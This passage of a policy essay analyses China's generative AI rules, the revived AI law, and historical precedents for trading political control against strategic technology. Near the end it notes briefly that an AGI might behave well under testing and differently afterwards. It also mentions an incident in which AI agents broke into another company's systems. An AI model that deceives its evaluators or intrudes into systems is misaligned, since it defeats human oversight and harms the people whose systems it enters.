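Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. It differs from the final text, in AGORA's copy, on these points:

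| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of answers | Answers must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve data in these respects |
| Forbidden answers | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must act promptly, correct the model and tell regulators, with no three-month deadline |
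| Penalties where other laws provide none | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension |
| Scope | No exemption for research | Exemption for research and internal use |
| Safety assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence or mobilise the public |
| Users | Companies must check real names and may not profile users | Neither rule appears |

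The draft's standard for training data was impossible to meet. If a developer collected a billion web pages and 99.999 percent were accurate, 10,000 inaccurate pages would remain. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) describes the change from the draft to the final text as a move from regulating outcomes to regulating conduct. Under the final text, a developer whose chatbot invents a court case is not automatically in breach if the developer has made a real effort to prevent such errors.

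The research exemption matters most for frontier development, but it may partly have clarified the draft's existing scope. In the English translation, the draft covers research and development as well as public services, while the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using AI *in order to* serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered purely internal research, though a cautious lab could hardly have relied on that interpretation.

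Dropping the fines was a small concession. The maximum was about $14,000, a trivial amount for Baidu, and the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws still applied. The requirement to retrain a model also survived in a weaker form. Under the final text, a company must still correct its model through measures such as further training, which Sun and Zeng leave out when they write that it now merely has to stop, remove and report illegal content.

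The political rules didn't loosen. The draft and the final text both require chatbots to follow core socialist values and hold the company responsible for what its chatbot produces. The final text added harm to national security and harm to the nation's image to the list of banned political content. It also extended the bans to users and authorised the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules. Sun and Zeng think inspectors gained the power to demand the training data itself, whereas the draft required only a description.

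Officials therefore dropped requirements that developers couldn't meet or that interfered with their business, but kept control of political speech. This fits the view that officials relax rules on products when those rules slow growth too much, although they didn't relax the most politically important ones at all.

### Who wanted softer rules

Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published suggestions for softening it. Singer and Sheehan write that Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. They quote the title of an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The argument was well chosen because it presented faster development as a way to achieve what the security officials wanted.

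Sun and Zeng add Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii and several other companies to the list, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry. They say only that this feedback appears to have influenced the final text. The CAC approved the new version internally on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation closed, which suggests it was easily persuaded.

The leadership was also becoming friendlier to technology companies in general. China's premier publicly supported the big internet platforms the week the final rules came out, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributed the changes to China's need to compete for leadership in AI. Companies and scholars probably influenced the details, but the leadership already wanted what they were asking for.

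Officials may also have decided that chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot gives its answer to one person, while a social media post can reach millions. A chatbot's occasional forbidden answer about Tiananmen does much less damage to the Party than a viral post. Officials who reached this conclusion could have relaxed the rules even if China had been ahead.

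### From the CAC to the NDRC

Sheehan says the leadership decided after ChatGPT that it couldn't leave AI policy mainly to the CAC, a content regulator focused on control. The CAC's officials would have to answer for a chatbot that insulted Xi, but nobody would blame them if China fell six months further behind. The leaders chose the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. It is responsible for the whole economy, so it has a stronger reason to consider both risks.

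Much of this account comes from what people have told Sheehan, and he is careful about how much he knows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The NDRC became the coordinator | Sheehan states this as fact, but the government never announced it |
| This happened in the second half of 2023 | Sheehan's belief, within a range of 2023 to 2024 |
| The NDRC leads a small committee drawn from several agencies | Sheehan's guess; the NDRC may do the work itself |
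| Vice Premier He Lifeng became worried about AI and jobs, and commissioned a study | Rumour, according to Sheehan |

The public evidence is thinner. The NDRC signed the final chatbot rules, although Sheehan doesn't list it among the CAC's partners on earlier AI rules. Its place in the order of signatures is weaker evidence. Singer and Sheehan note that it signed second, after the CAC, and that the order partly reflects an agency's influence, but the six agencies after the CAC appear in the State Council's usual order of precedence. The education ministry signed third, ahead of the industry ministry, though it is hardly more important to AI.

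The NDRC also began promoting assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. A ministry can use such an assessment to object formally before another agency publishes a rule like the April draft.

Sheehan has heard that the CAC now helps companies comply, while the NDRC is increasingly worried about unemployment. If both reports are true, the move didn't simply replace a strict agency with a lenient one, and the NDRC may slow down parts of AI development even though it was supposed to speed it up.

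### The law that keeps slipping

China has no comprehensive AI law and instead regulates AI through narrower rules. On 31 May 2023 the State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plan for the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). This was six months after ChatGPT's release, so the shock of that release had not yet deterred the leadership from pursuing a major new law.

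The government then delayed the law while it concentrated on catching up, and the 2025 legislative plan didn't include it. The omission came after DeepSeek had impressed the world that January, when Chinese leaders had most reason to feel confident.

Comprehensive AI legislation returned to the agenda in stages in 2026. In March the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation. In May the State Council called in its new plan for speeding up comprehensive legislation on AI's "healthy development". The national legislature's standing committee was more cautious. Its plan called for research and drafting, with any review depending on circumstances, as quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026).

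On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's high-technology department, announced that the government would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin reported that the plans also cover:

- laws on data, computing power and algorithms
- rules for important uses of AI
- safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system, from development to use

Officials will also monitor AI's effects on jobs and revise rules that become outdated, according to press reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports give no timetable or draft text.

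The phrase "whole life" could mean that labs must meet safety standards during development, before a model reaches the public. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which Sun and Zeng considered a likely forerunner of a national law, wasn't limited to public services. If the national law follows it, labs could lose the research exemption they gained in 2023.

But a comprehensive law could also make developers' work easier. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the same academy, told Legal Daily that unclear rules on owning, trading and using data were the industry's most serious legal obstacle. He wants the law to put innovation first and allow supervised experiments. He also wants to give today's filing and safety assessment rules higher legal status, which would make them harder to ignore. A lab might welcome the support for innovation but dislike the stronger rules, so the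 law's return doesn't by itself mean that control is taking priority over catching up.

### Confidence or alarm

Officials have given evidence for both explanations, sometimes on the same day. On 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI law and said China should make sure its AI "horse" ran both fast and steadily. He boasted that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, and he also called for risk monitoring, emergency responses and action on jobs, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

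Wang sounded more worried in November and mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world that year. But according to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026), Wang also said that a Chinese model had helped deal with an international emergency. Wang concluded that countries should cooperate more, including on reporting software vulnerabilities.

Confidence after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was probably not enough on its own to revive the law, since the law did not return to that year's plan. Alarm at the incidents of summer 2026 can't explain the revival either, because the State Council had put the law back on its agenda two months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. The incidents better explain why officials were talking about safety across the whole life of AI systems by November.

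Angela Zhang suggests another possibility in the DigiChina forum. China's latest five-year plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and intervene quickly when specific risks appear. They often put off major legislation until the problems are widespread and politically important. By 2026 officials could point to many such problems, including deepfakes, agents with access to people's email and fear of unemployment. This explains the timing better than DeepSeek's success does, although it could fit almost any date, because officials can wait until a problem seems important enough to them.

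The simplest explanation may be that the law was always going to take years. Zhi says China deliberately starts with narrow rules and writes a general law once it understands the technology. Local governments are still experimenting. In October 2026, Liaowang, a magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua, wrote that local AI laws were preparing the way for more forward-looking safety rules.

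### Whether control rises and falls with confidence

Singer and Sheehan think Chinese AI policy follows a cycle. When the leadership feels technologically vulnerable, it loosens control and uses technology to promote growth, and when it feels strong, it tightens control again. The economy matters too, because a government with strong growth can better afford to upset its companies. The record since 2017 fits this hypothesis only partly:

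| Period | How secure China's leaders probably felt | What they did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind in AI, with steady growth | Invested heavily and regulated little | Yes |
| 2020 to 2021 | Strong in AI, with a rapid recovery in 2021 | Cracked down on platforms and began regulating algorithms | Yes |
| Early 2022 | Still strong in AI, but with a weakening economy | Signalled an end to the platform crackdown | Only if the economy matters more |
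| Early 2023 | Behind in AI, with a weak economy | Drafted strict chatbot rules and planned an AI law | No |
| Mid-2023 to 2024 | Behind in AI, with a weak economy | Softened the rules and delayed the law | Yes |
| 2025 | Confident in AI, with a weak economy | Required labels on AI content, but left the law out of the plan | Partly |
| 2026 | Proud of Chinese models, but worried about jobs and safety | Revived the law and tightened travel controls | Yes, but alarm could also explain it |

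The mismatch in early 2023 may be only a delay, because the CAC already had a way of writing rules and needed a few months to notice that the leadership's priorities had changed. But if the hypothesis allows for delays of any length, almost nothing could disprove it.

In 2025 officials treated DeepSeek much as the hypothesis predicts. Provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers, and told recruiters not to approach its staff. But these controls protected a valuable company from outsiders and put no new limits on what it could train.

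The seven rows make the evidence look stronger than it is, because policy clearly changed direction only about three times: towards control in 2020, towards growth in 2023, and partly back towards control in 2025 and 2026. If each change were equally likely to go either way, random guesses would be right all three times in one case out of eight. Singer and Sheehan also developed their idea from the earlier changes, so only events since they published it in July 2025 can properly test it.

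They predicted that an improving economy might make the leadership more willing to impose controls. The leadership did impose them, but youth unemployment was as high in August 2026 as a year earlier, so better job prospects for young people can't be the reason. Concern about technology, whether out of pride or fear, seems to have mattered more this time.

Another problem is that outsiders can't observe leaders' confidence directly and may infer it from the policies they are trying to explain. If they treat strict rules as a sign that leaders feel secure, the theory will always appear to work. Officials also disagree with each other and with industry. Two months after Jiang boasted about downloads, Huawei's Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to be dangerous.

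### If the gap with American models changes

The hypothesis predicts that if Chinese models fell further behind, officials would speed up filing, ask less of developers and turn the AI law into a plan for promoting the industry. They would probably keep the bans on political content, as they did when they felt furthest behind in 2023. The best labs would benefit only modestly. If content rules delay a large lab by between a week and a month a year, abolishing all of them would do little to close a gap that had grown from seven months to 14.

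If Chinese models caught up, officials would probably tighten control by restricting travel for more researchers, limiting the release of open-weight models and extending the law to research. Regulation would then help China when it fell behind and hold it back when it did well. But the new controls would keep China from taking the lead only if they affected training, and so far hardly any controls have.

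Officials who mainly feared accidents would tighten the rules after a serious one even if China were falling behind, while officials who followed the confidence cycle would be loosening them. The best test of the two explanations would therefore be a major accident with a Chinese model while American labs were extending their lead.

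## Precedents for trading control for strategic technology

Chinese leaders were choosing between political control and technology long before ChatGPT. They gave weapons scientists freedoms that they denied to other intellectuals, let experts direct a large research programme, and connected China to the internet. But Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution crippled civilian science in the 1960s, and in 2021 the government shut down bitcoin mining, an industry in which China led the world. These cases give some idea of when the Party will relax control to get a technology and whether it might do so for AGI.

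### The bomb

In 1945 Mao said that nuclear weapons couldn't decide wars. *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* (Feigenbaum 1999) quotes him telling military leaders in October 1954 that such weapons had changed warfare dramatically and that China hadn't "the faintest understanding" of them. Later that month Mao told India's prime minister that China needed its own. China's leaders approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. They had good reason to feel threatened, since one historian has counted seven explicit American nuclear warnings to China in the 1950s.

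China's nuclear and missile programme survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the country in a few years. In 1961 military leaders argued over whether to spend scarce money on ordinary weapons or on nuclear bombs and missiles. According to *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (Feigenbaum 2017), a secret report on Japan's technical progress tipped the argument towards advanced weapons, and Mao also intervened in their favour.

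The scientists got unusual freedom as well as money. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programmes, had teams compete with rival designs, and his managers let scientists pursue new ideas even when this conflicted with Mao's hostility to elites. Feigenbaum describes this management style as "remarkably flexible" and absent from most of the state-run economy. In 1961 the Party issued rules that guaranteed scientists five of their six working days for research, which limited the time they had to spend in political meetings. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

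By then the Cultural Revolution was a year old. Mao had launched it to smash a bureaucracy that he thought was draining the revolution's energy, and intellectuals were among its main targets. A defence committee under Nie was responsible for missiles and nuclear weapons, while the civilian Chinese Academy of Sciences was responsible for the closely related project to build China's first satellite. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009) reports that Premier Zhou Enlai tried to protect both. He and Nie largely succeeded with the weapons, but he failed with the satellite. Zhao Jiuzhang, the scientist who had done most to promote the satellite, lost his posts and died in October 1968, apparently by suicide.

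In March 1967 Zhou and Nie asked Mao to put defence research organisations under military management. Mao agreed, and the army took over the whole space effort. The satellite's new managers threw out most of Zhao's scientific instruments. Leaders had wanted a satellite more advanced than the first American and Soviet ones, but this one could only broadcast the opening of "The East Is Red", a song in praise of Mao.

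The satellite reached orbit in April 1970, ahead of the original target of 1971. Although the launch was early, politics had deprived China of most of the satellite's scientific value and one of the country's best scientists.

The contrast between the two projects is useful evidence because they had the same leaders, faced the same campaign and needed much of the same rocket technology. But the contrast doesn't show why the weapons fared better. The weapons mattered more to national security and were already under military control, with test sites in remote deserts where few Red Guards could go. Either difference could have protected them.

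Even the weapons scientists weren't safe. In August 1966 Zhou had drawn up a list of people whom the Red Guards must leave alone, but it consisted mostly of senior officials and famous figures from outside the Party. On 8 June 1968, more than a year after the army took over, members of a political faction in Beijing beat to death Yao Tongbin, who directed the institute that developed materials for China's rockets. Zhou then ordered officials to identify other experts who needed special protection. The Party's leaders couldn't save Yao even though they considered his programme vital, so a promise to exempt AI researchers from a future campaign might offer little protection.

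The leaders did keep control of the weapons themselves. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Mao and Zhou had authorised the test, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, despite an American journalist's later claim that Red Guards had launched the missile.

To get the bomb, the Party relaxed its ideological demands on the scientists, but it still controlled them by putting them under military command and requiring secrecy. A weapons designer could criticise a colleague's design more freely than a university lecturer could, but couldn't publish it, discuss it with foreigners or leave for another job.

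The official account may also be too flattering to Nie and Zhou. Kulacki and Lewis warn that political authorities vet Chinese histories of the space programme, and much of what Feigenbaum reports about Nie's methods comes from Nie's own memoirs. The scientists may have had less freedom than the memoirs suggest, though the tests and the deaths are not in doubt.

### The 863 Programme

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader. They warned that other countries were investing heavily in advanced technology and urged China to do the same. Deng replied two days later that the government "must not delay". The result was the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter.

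*National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution" for the program. But *The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz 2019) shows that Deng's handwritten reply put Premier Zhao Ziyang in charge, and that Zhao had been preparing such a policy since 1983. Zhao lost power in 1989 because he opposed martial law during the Tiananmen protests, and a later published version of Deng's note left out his name. This is another reason to be careful with official accounts of how leaders supported science.

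The scientists got far more money than they asked for. When officials asked how much the programme needed, Wang Ganchang was silent for a long time before suggesting 200 million yuan a year, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). The leadership approved 10 billion yuan over 15 years, or about 667 million a year. Spending later rose to roughly 15 billion yuan between 1991 and 1995 alone (Suttmeier and Cao, *China Faces the New Industrial Revolution*, 1999).

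Experts also had a large say in how the programme spent its money. A team of 124 experts developed the first 15 projects, and once the programme was running, expert panels set its priorities and chose what to fund. Civilian scientists and officials led five of the seven original planning groups, and the weapons agency led the other two. The Party had by then relaxed its control over scientific institutions in general, so the programme was part of a wider change.

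This was a real concession compared with the 1960s, but the Party gave up little political control. The panels could choose between two kinds of laser, for instance, but had no power over what anyone could read or say.

The Party kept that power and used it against some of the ideas behind the programme. Zhao's policy owed a lot to *The Third Wave*, a bestseller by the American futurist Alvin Toffler about the coming information society. In February 1984 a Party propaganda publication attacked Toffler for contradicting Marxism, and the authorities temporarily banned the book. Zhao's adviser Ma Hong then criticised it in public while continuing to work on the policy it had inspired. The State Council approved his plans about six weeks after the attack. When the leadership put Zhao under house arrest in 1989, it also kept his programme, and in 1991 Deng wrote an inscription praising it.

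The Party banned a book and removed a premier without giving up the technology both had promoted. This supports the view that political controls can be strict without doing much harm to research, at least when the research isn't itself political.

In *The Evolution of China's National Energy RD&D Programs*, Zhi, Su and colleagues (2013) studied energy research under 863 and two other national programmes. They found that scientists lost influence over decisions because leaders wanted technology that companies could sell and managers became less willing to take risks. This happened without a reversal of the original policy.

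### Letting in the internet

China got its first full connection to the internet in April 1994, when memories of the 1989 protests were still fresh. The internet was more dangerous to the Party than a missile laboratory or a research fund, because it let ordinary people find forbidden information and organise.

Chinese leaders accepted this trade-off largely because they feared falling behind. Nicholas Bequelin writes in The Ideas Letter that China needed some openness to catch up in science and technology, and that total censorship would have restricted that openness too much. Deng Xiaoping had made a similar argument for building a particle collider while China was still poor. According to Feigenbaum's 2017 article, Deng said that if China stayed out of such fields, the gap would only grow until it became extremely difficult to catch up.

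China's leaders took a risk when they connected the country to the internet in 1994, because they didn't yet know how to control it. Censorship developed alongside the network, as the government required international traffic to pass through approved gateways in 1996 and built the Great Firewall over the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Allowing internet access in China was a fairly small risk because so few people were online. In late 1997 the country had only about 620,000 internet users, or roughly one person in 2,000. Officials had several years to learn what to block before most of the country could see it. Foreign companies sold them the equipment and software to do so. Once the government blocked foreign platforms, Chinese companies could build their own versions without competing with the originals.

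The Party also set itself an achievable goal. In Bequelin's account, the censors try to stop outbursts of online outrage from leaving a lasting memory of resistance. The Party didn't try to suppress every complaint, and people still use Chinese social media to spread outrage about corruption or unsafe food.

The internet is the best precedent for Chinese leaders who expect to get AI's benefits without losing control. Their predecessors let in a technology that many foreigners expected to weaken them, then learned to filter it and later to use it for surveillance. But a single success can make people overconfident. Those earlier leaders may have been skilful, or they may have been lucky that the internet grew slowly enough for them to keep up.

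### When technology lost

The Cultural Revolution damaged civilian science far beyond one satellite. CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectural Community During the Cultural Revolution* records that the number of publications available by subscription in China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968. Britain had received no Chinese scientific journals since October 1966. Universities stopped normal admissions, and the national entrance examination didn't return until 1977.

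The missing generation of students later left China short of senior scientists. Suttmeier and Cao wrote in 1999 that about three-quarters of the country's senior scientists would retire by 2000, and that research institutes were struggling to replace them. Many of the younger people who could have replaced them had gone abroad to study and stayed there.

The Cultural Revolution is evidence that one sufficiently powerful leader can wreck Chinese science for reasons unrelated to science. It was not a decision to put control ahead of technology. Mao wanted to break the Party's own bureaucracy, and the Red Guards had, in Kulacki and Lewis's words, "no clear lines of authority", so the country became harder to govern. No AI policy since 2022 has been nearly as destructive.

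The 2021 ban on bitcoin mining was much more deliberate. Miners run many specialised computers that process bitcoin transactions and earn new coins in return. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about three-quarters of the world's mining power in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on mining and trading. Provinces closed the mines over the following weeks, and in September the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. The NDRC helped write the order to phase out mining.

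Cambridge's estimate of China's share fell to zero by July, then rose to about 22 percent in September. The industry is unlikely to have disappeared and returned within three months. Cambridge relied on miners' internet addresses, and some miners probably disguised theirs and later became less careful. Even on the higher figure, the ban cut China's share by half in five months.

China banned cryptocurrency mining even though it led the industry. Officials objected to mining because it used a lot of electricity and because cryptocurrencies encouraged speculation and helped people move money out of the country. But the government lost little that it valued, since mining did almost nothing for science, defence or the rest of the economy. An AI lab contributes to all three, so the ban is weak evidence that officials would close one.

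### Four questions

The cases differ in how badly the leaders wanted the technology and how easily they could contain it:

| Case | Did leaders think it vital to national survival? | Could they wall it off from society? | Did it depend on private firms? | Could it serve control afterwards? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and missiles | Yes | Mostly | No | Hardly, at home | Leaders gave scientists technical freedom under military command |
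| 863 Programme | No, but important for growth and defence | Mostly | No | Some of it, such as computing | Experts chose the projects |
| Internet | No, but important for catching up | No | Increasingly | Yes | Leaders admitted it, then filtered it |
| Civilian science, 1966 to 1976 | No | No, because it needed universities | No | Possibly, but Mao had other aims | Research and teaching collapsed |
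| Bitcoin mining | No | The machines, but not the money | Yes | Hardly | Leaders banned it |

None of the four questions predicts every result. Nuclear weapons were the only technology that leaders thought vital to survival, but leaders also made concessions for the 863 Program and the internet. Private companies were important to both the internet and bitcoin mining, but China let the internet grow and banned bitcoin mining. State ownership did not protect universities and institutes in the 1960s.

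The precedents best fit the rule that the Party accepts a technology if it badly wants the benefits and can either contain the technology or turn it to its own use. Bitcoin mining fits this rule because it offered few benefits and nobody could contain the effects of the coins. The Cultural Revolution doesn't fit the rule well, because civilian science suffered even though it was useful and easy for the state to supervise.

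Even this rule is weaker than it looks, because four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and a rule that fits most of only five cases is easy to find. The decisions also span more than 60 years and several very different leaders. Only one of the five, the bitcoin ban, happened under Xi, and it went against the technology, as his platform crackdown did at first.

### Where AGI is different

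Chinese leaders don't yet seem to consider AGI vital to national survival. By 1955, China's leaders knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and American officials had threatened to use one on China. Nobody has demonstrated the power of AGI in a comparable way. The closest thing so far is American models that are very good at hacking, which have alarmed the minister of state security. A successful attack on China's power grid with such a model could change leaders' minds much faster than more written arguments about intelligence explosions.

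AGI is also much harder to isolate from the rest of society than a nuclear weapons programme. The core of a bomb programme is a few thousand scientists and engineers working in secret, and the bomb can deter an enemy without being used. A general AI system is useful mainly because many people use it, in offices, factories, hospitals and homes.

A laboratory could train AGI without releasing it to the public, much as China developed its bomb in secret. A secret system could still design weapons, find flaws in foreign software or do AI research. If leaders wanted AGI mainly for military power, the nuclear precedent would fit fairly well, and they might free one laboratory's researchers from ordinary political demands while watching them much more closely. If they wanted AGI mainly for economic growth, they would have to let the public use it, as they did with the internet. They would have less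 time to prepare, because a new chatbot can reach millions of phones in a week, whereas it took years for most Chinese people to get online.

China's dependence on private firms also weakens the nuclear analogy. Nie could assign scientists to rival teams and pay for both, and the scientists had nowhere else to go. DeepSeek and Moonshot have to satisfy investors or customers, and their best people could earn a fortune abroad if the government let them leave. The state could nationalise a lab and give it every advanced chip in China, but the researchers would then work for a ministry. They could easily lose influence, as scientists in the 863 program did when their managers became afraid of risk. To avoid this, the state would have to manage researchers as Nie did, as well as fund them as he did.

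A national campaign for AGI could also fail by rewarding exaggerated claims. In the summer of 1958, after Mao called for a Chinese satellite, 43 groups at the Academy of Sciences proposed 972 projects and claimed that 102 of them would surpass advanced international standards. The academy promised a satellite within 15 months, which was impossible. If Xi declared AGI a national priority, local officials and companies would have strong reasons to describe whatever they were already building as AGI. Benchmarks would expose some of this, but possibly only after a lot of money and many chips had gone to the wrong people.

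These precedents offer little guidance on the danger of losing control of AGI. Mao and Zhou could decide when to fire a nuclear missile, and the missile had no goals of its own. The Great Firewall works because the government can inspect internet traffic, and the network carrying it can't deceive the inspectors. An AGI might behave well while officials were testing it and differently afterwards. The Party's experience with the internet could therefore make its leaders overconfident, because they learned to control how people use a technology rather than the technology itself.

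Chinese leaders also had foreign examples to follow when they chose the bomb, the satellite and the internet, so they knew that each was possible and roughly what it was good for. Even in 1986, when Zhao told scientists that nobody could yet know which technologies would help the economy most, his programme mainly aimed to narrow a gap with other countries. The precedents are therefore much better evidence of what China would do after an American company built AGI than of whether China would try to build it first.

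China tested its first nuclear weapon 19 years after the United States and still gained a deterrent. Coming second might not be good enough with AGI if recursive self-improvement let an American lab pull far ahead while China was still deciding how much control to give up.
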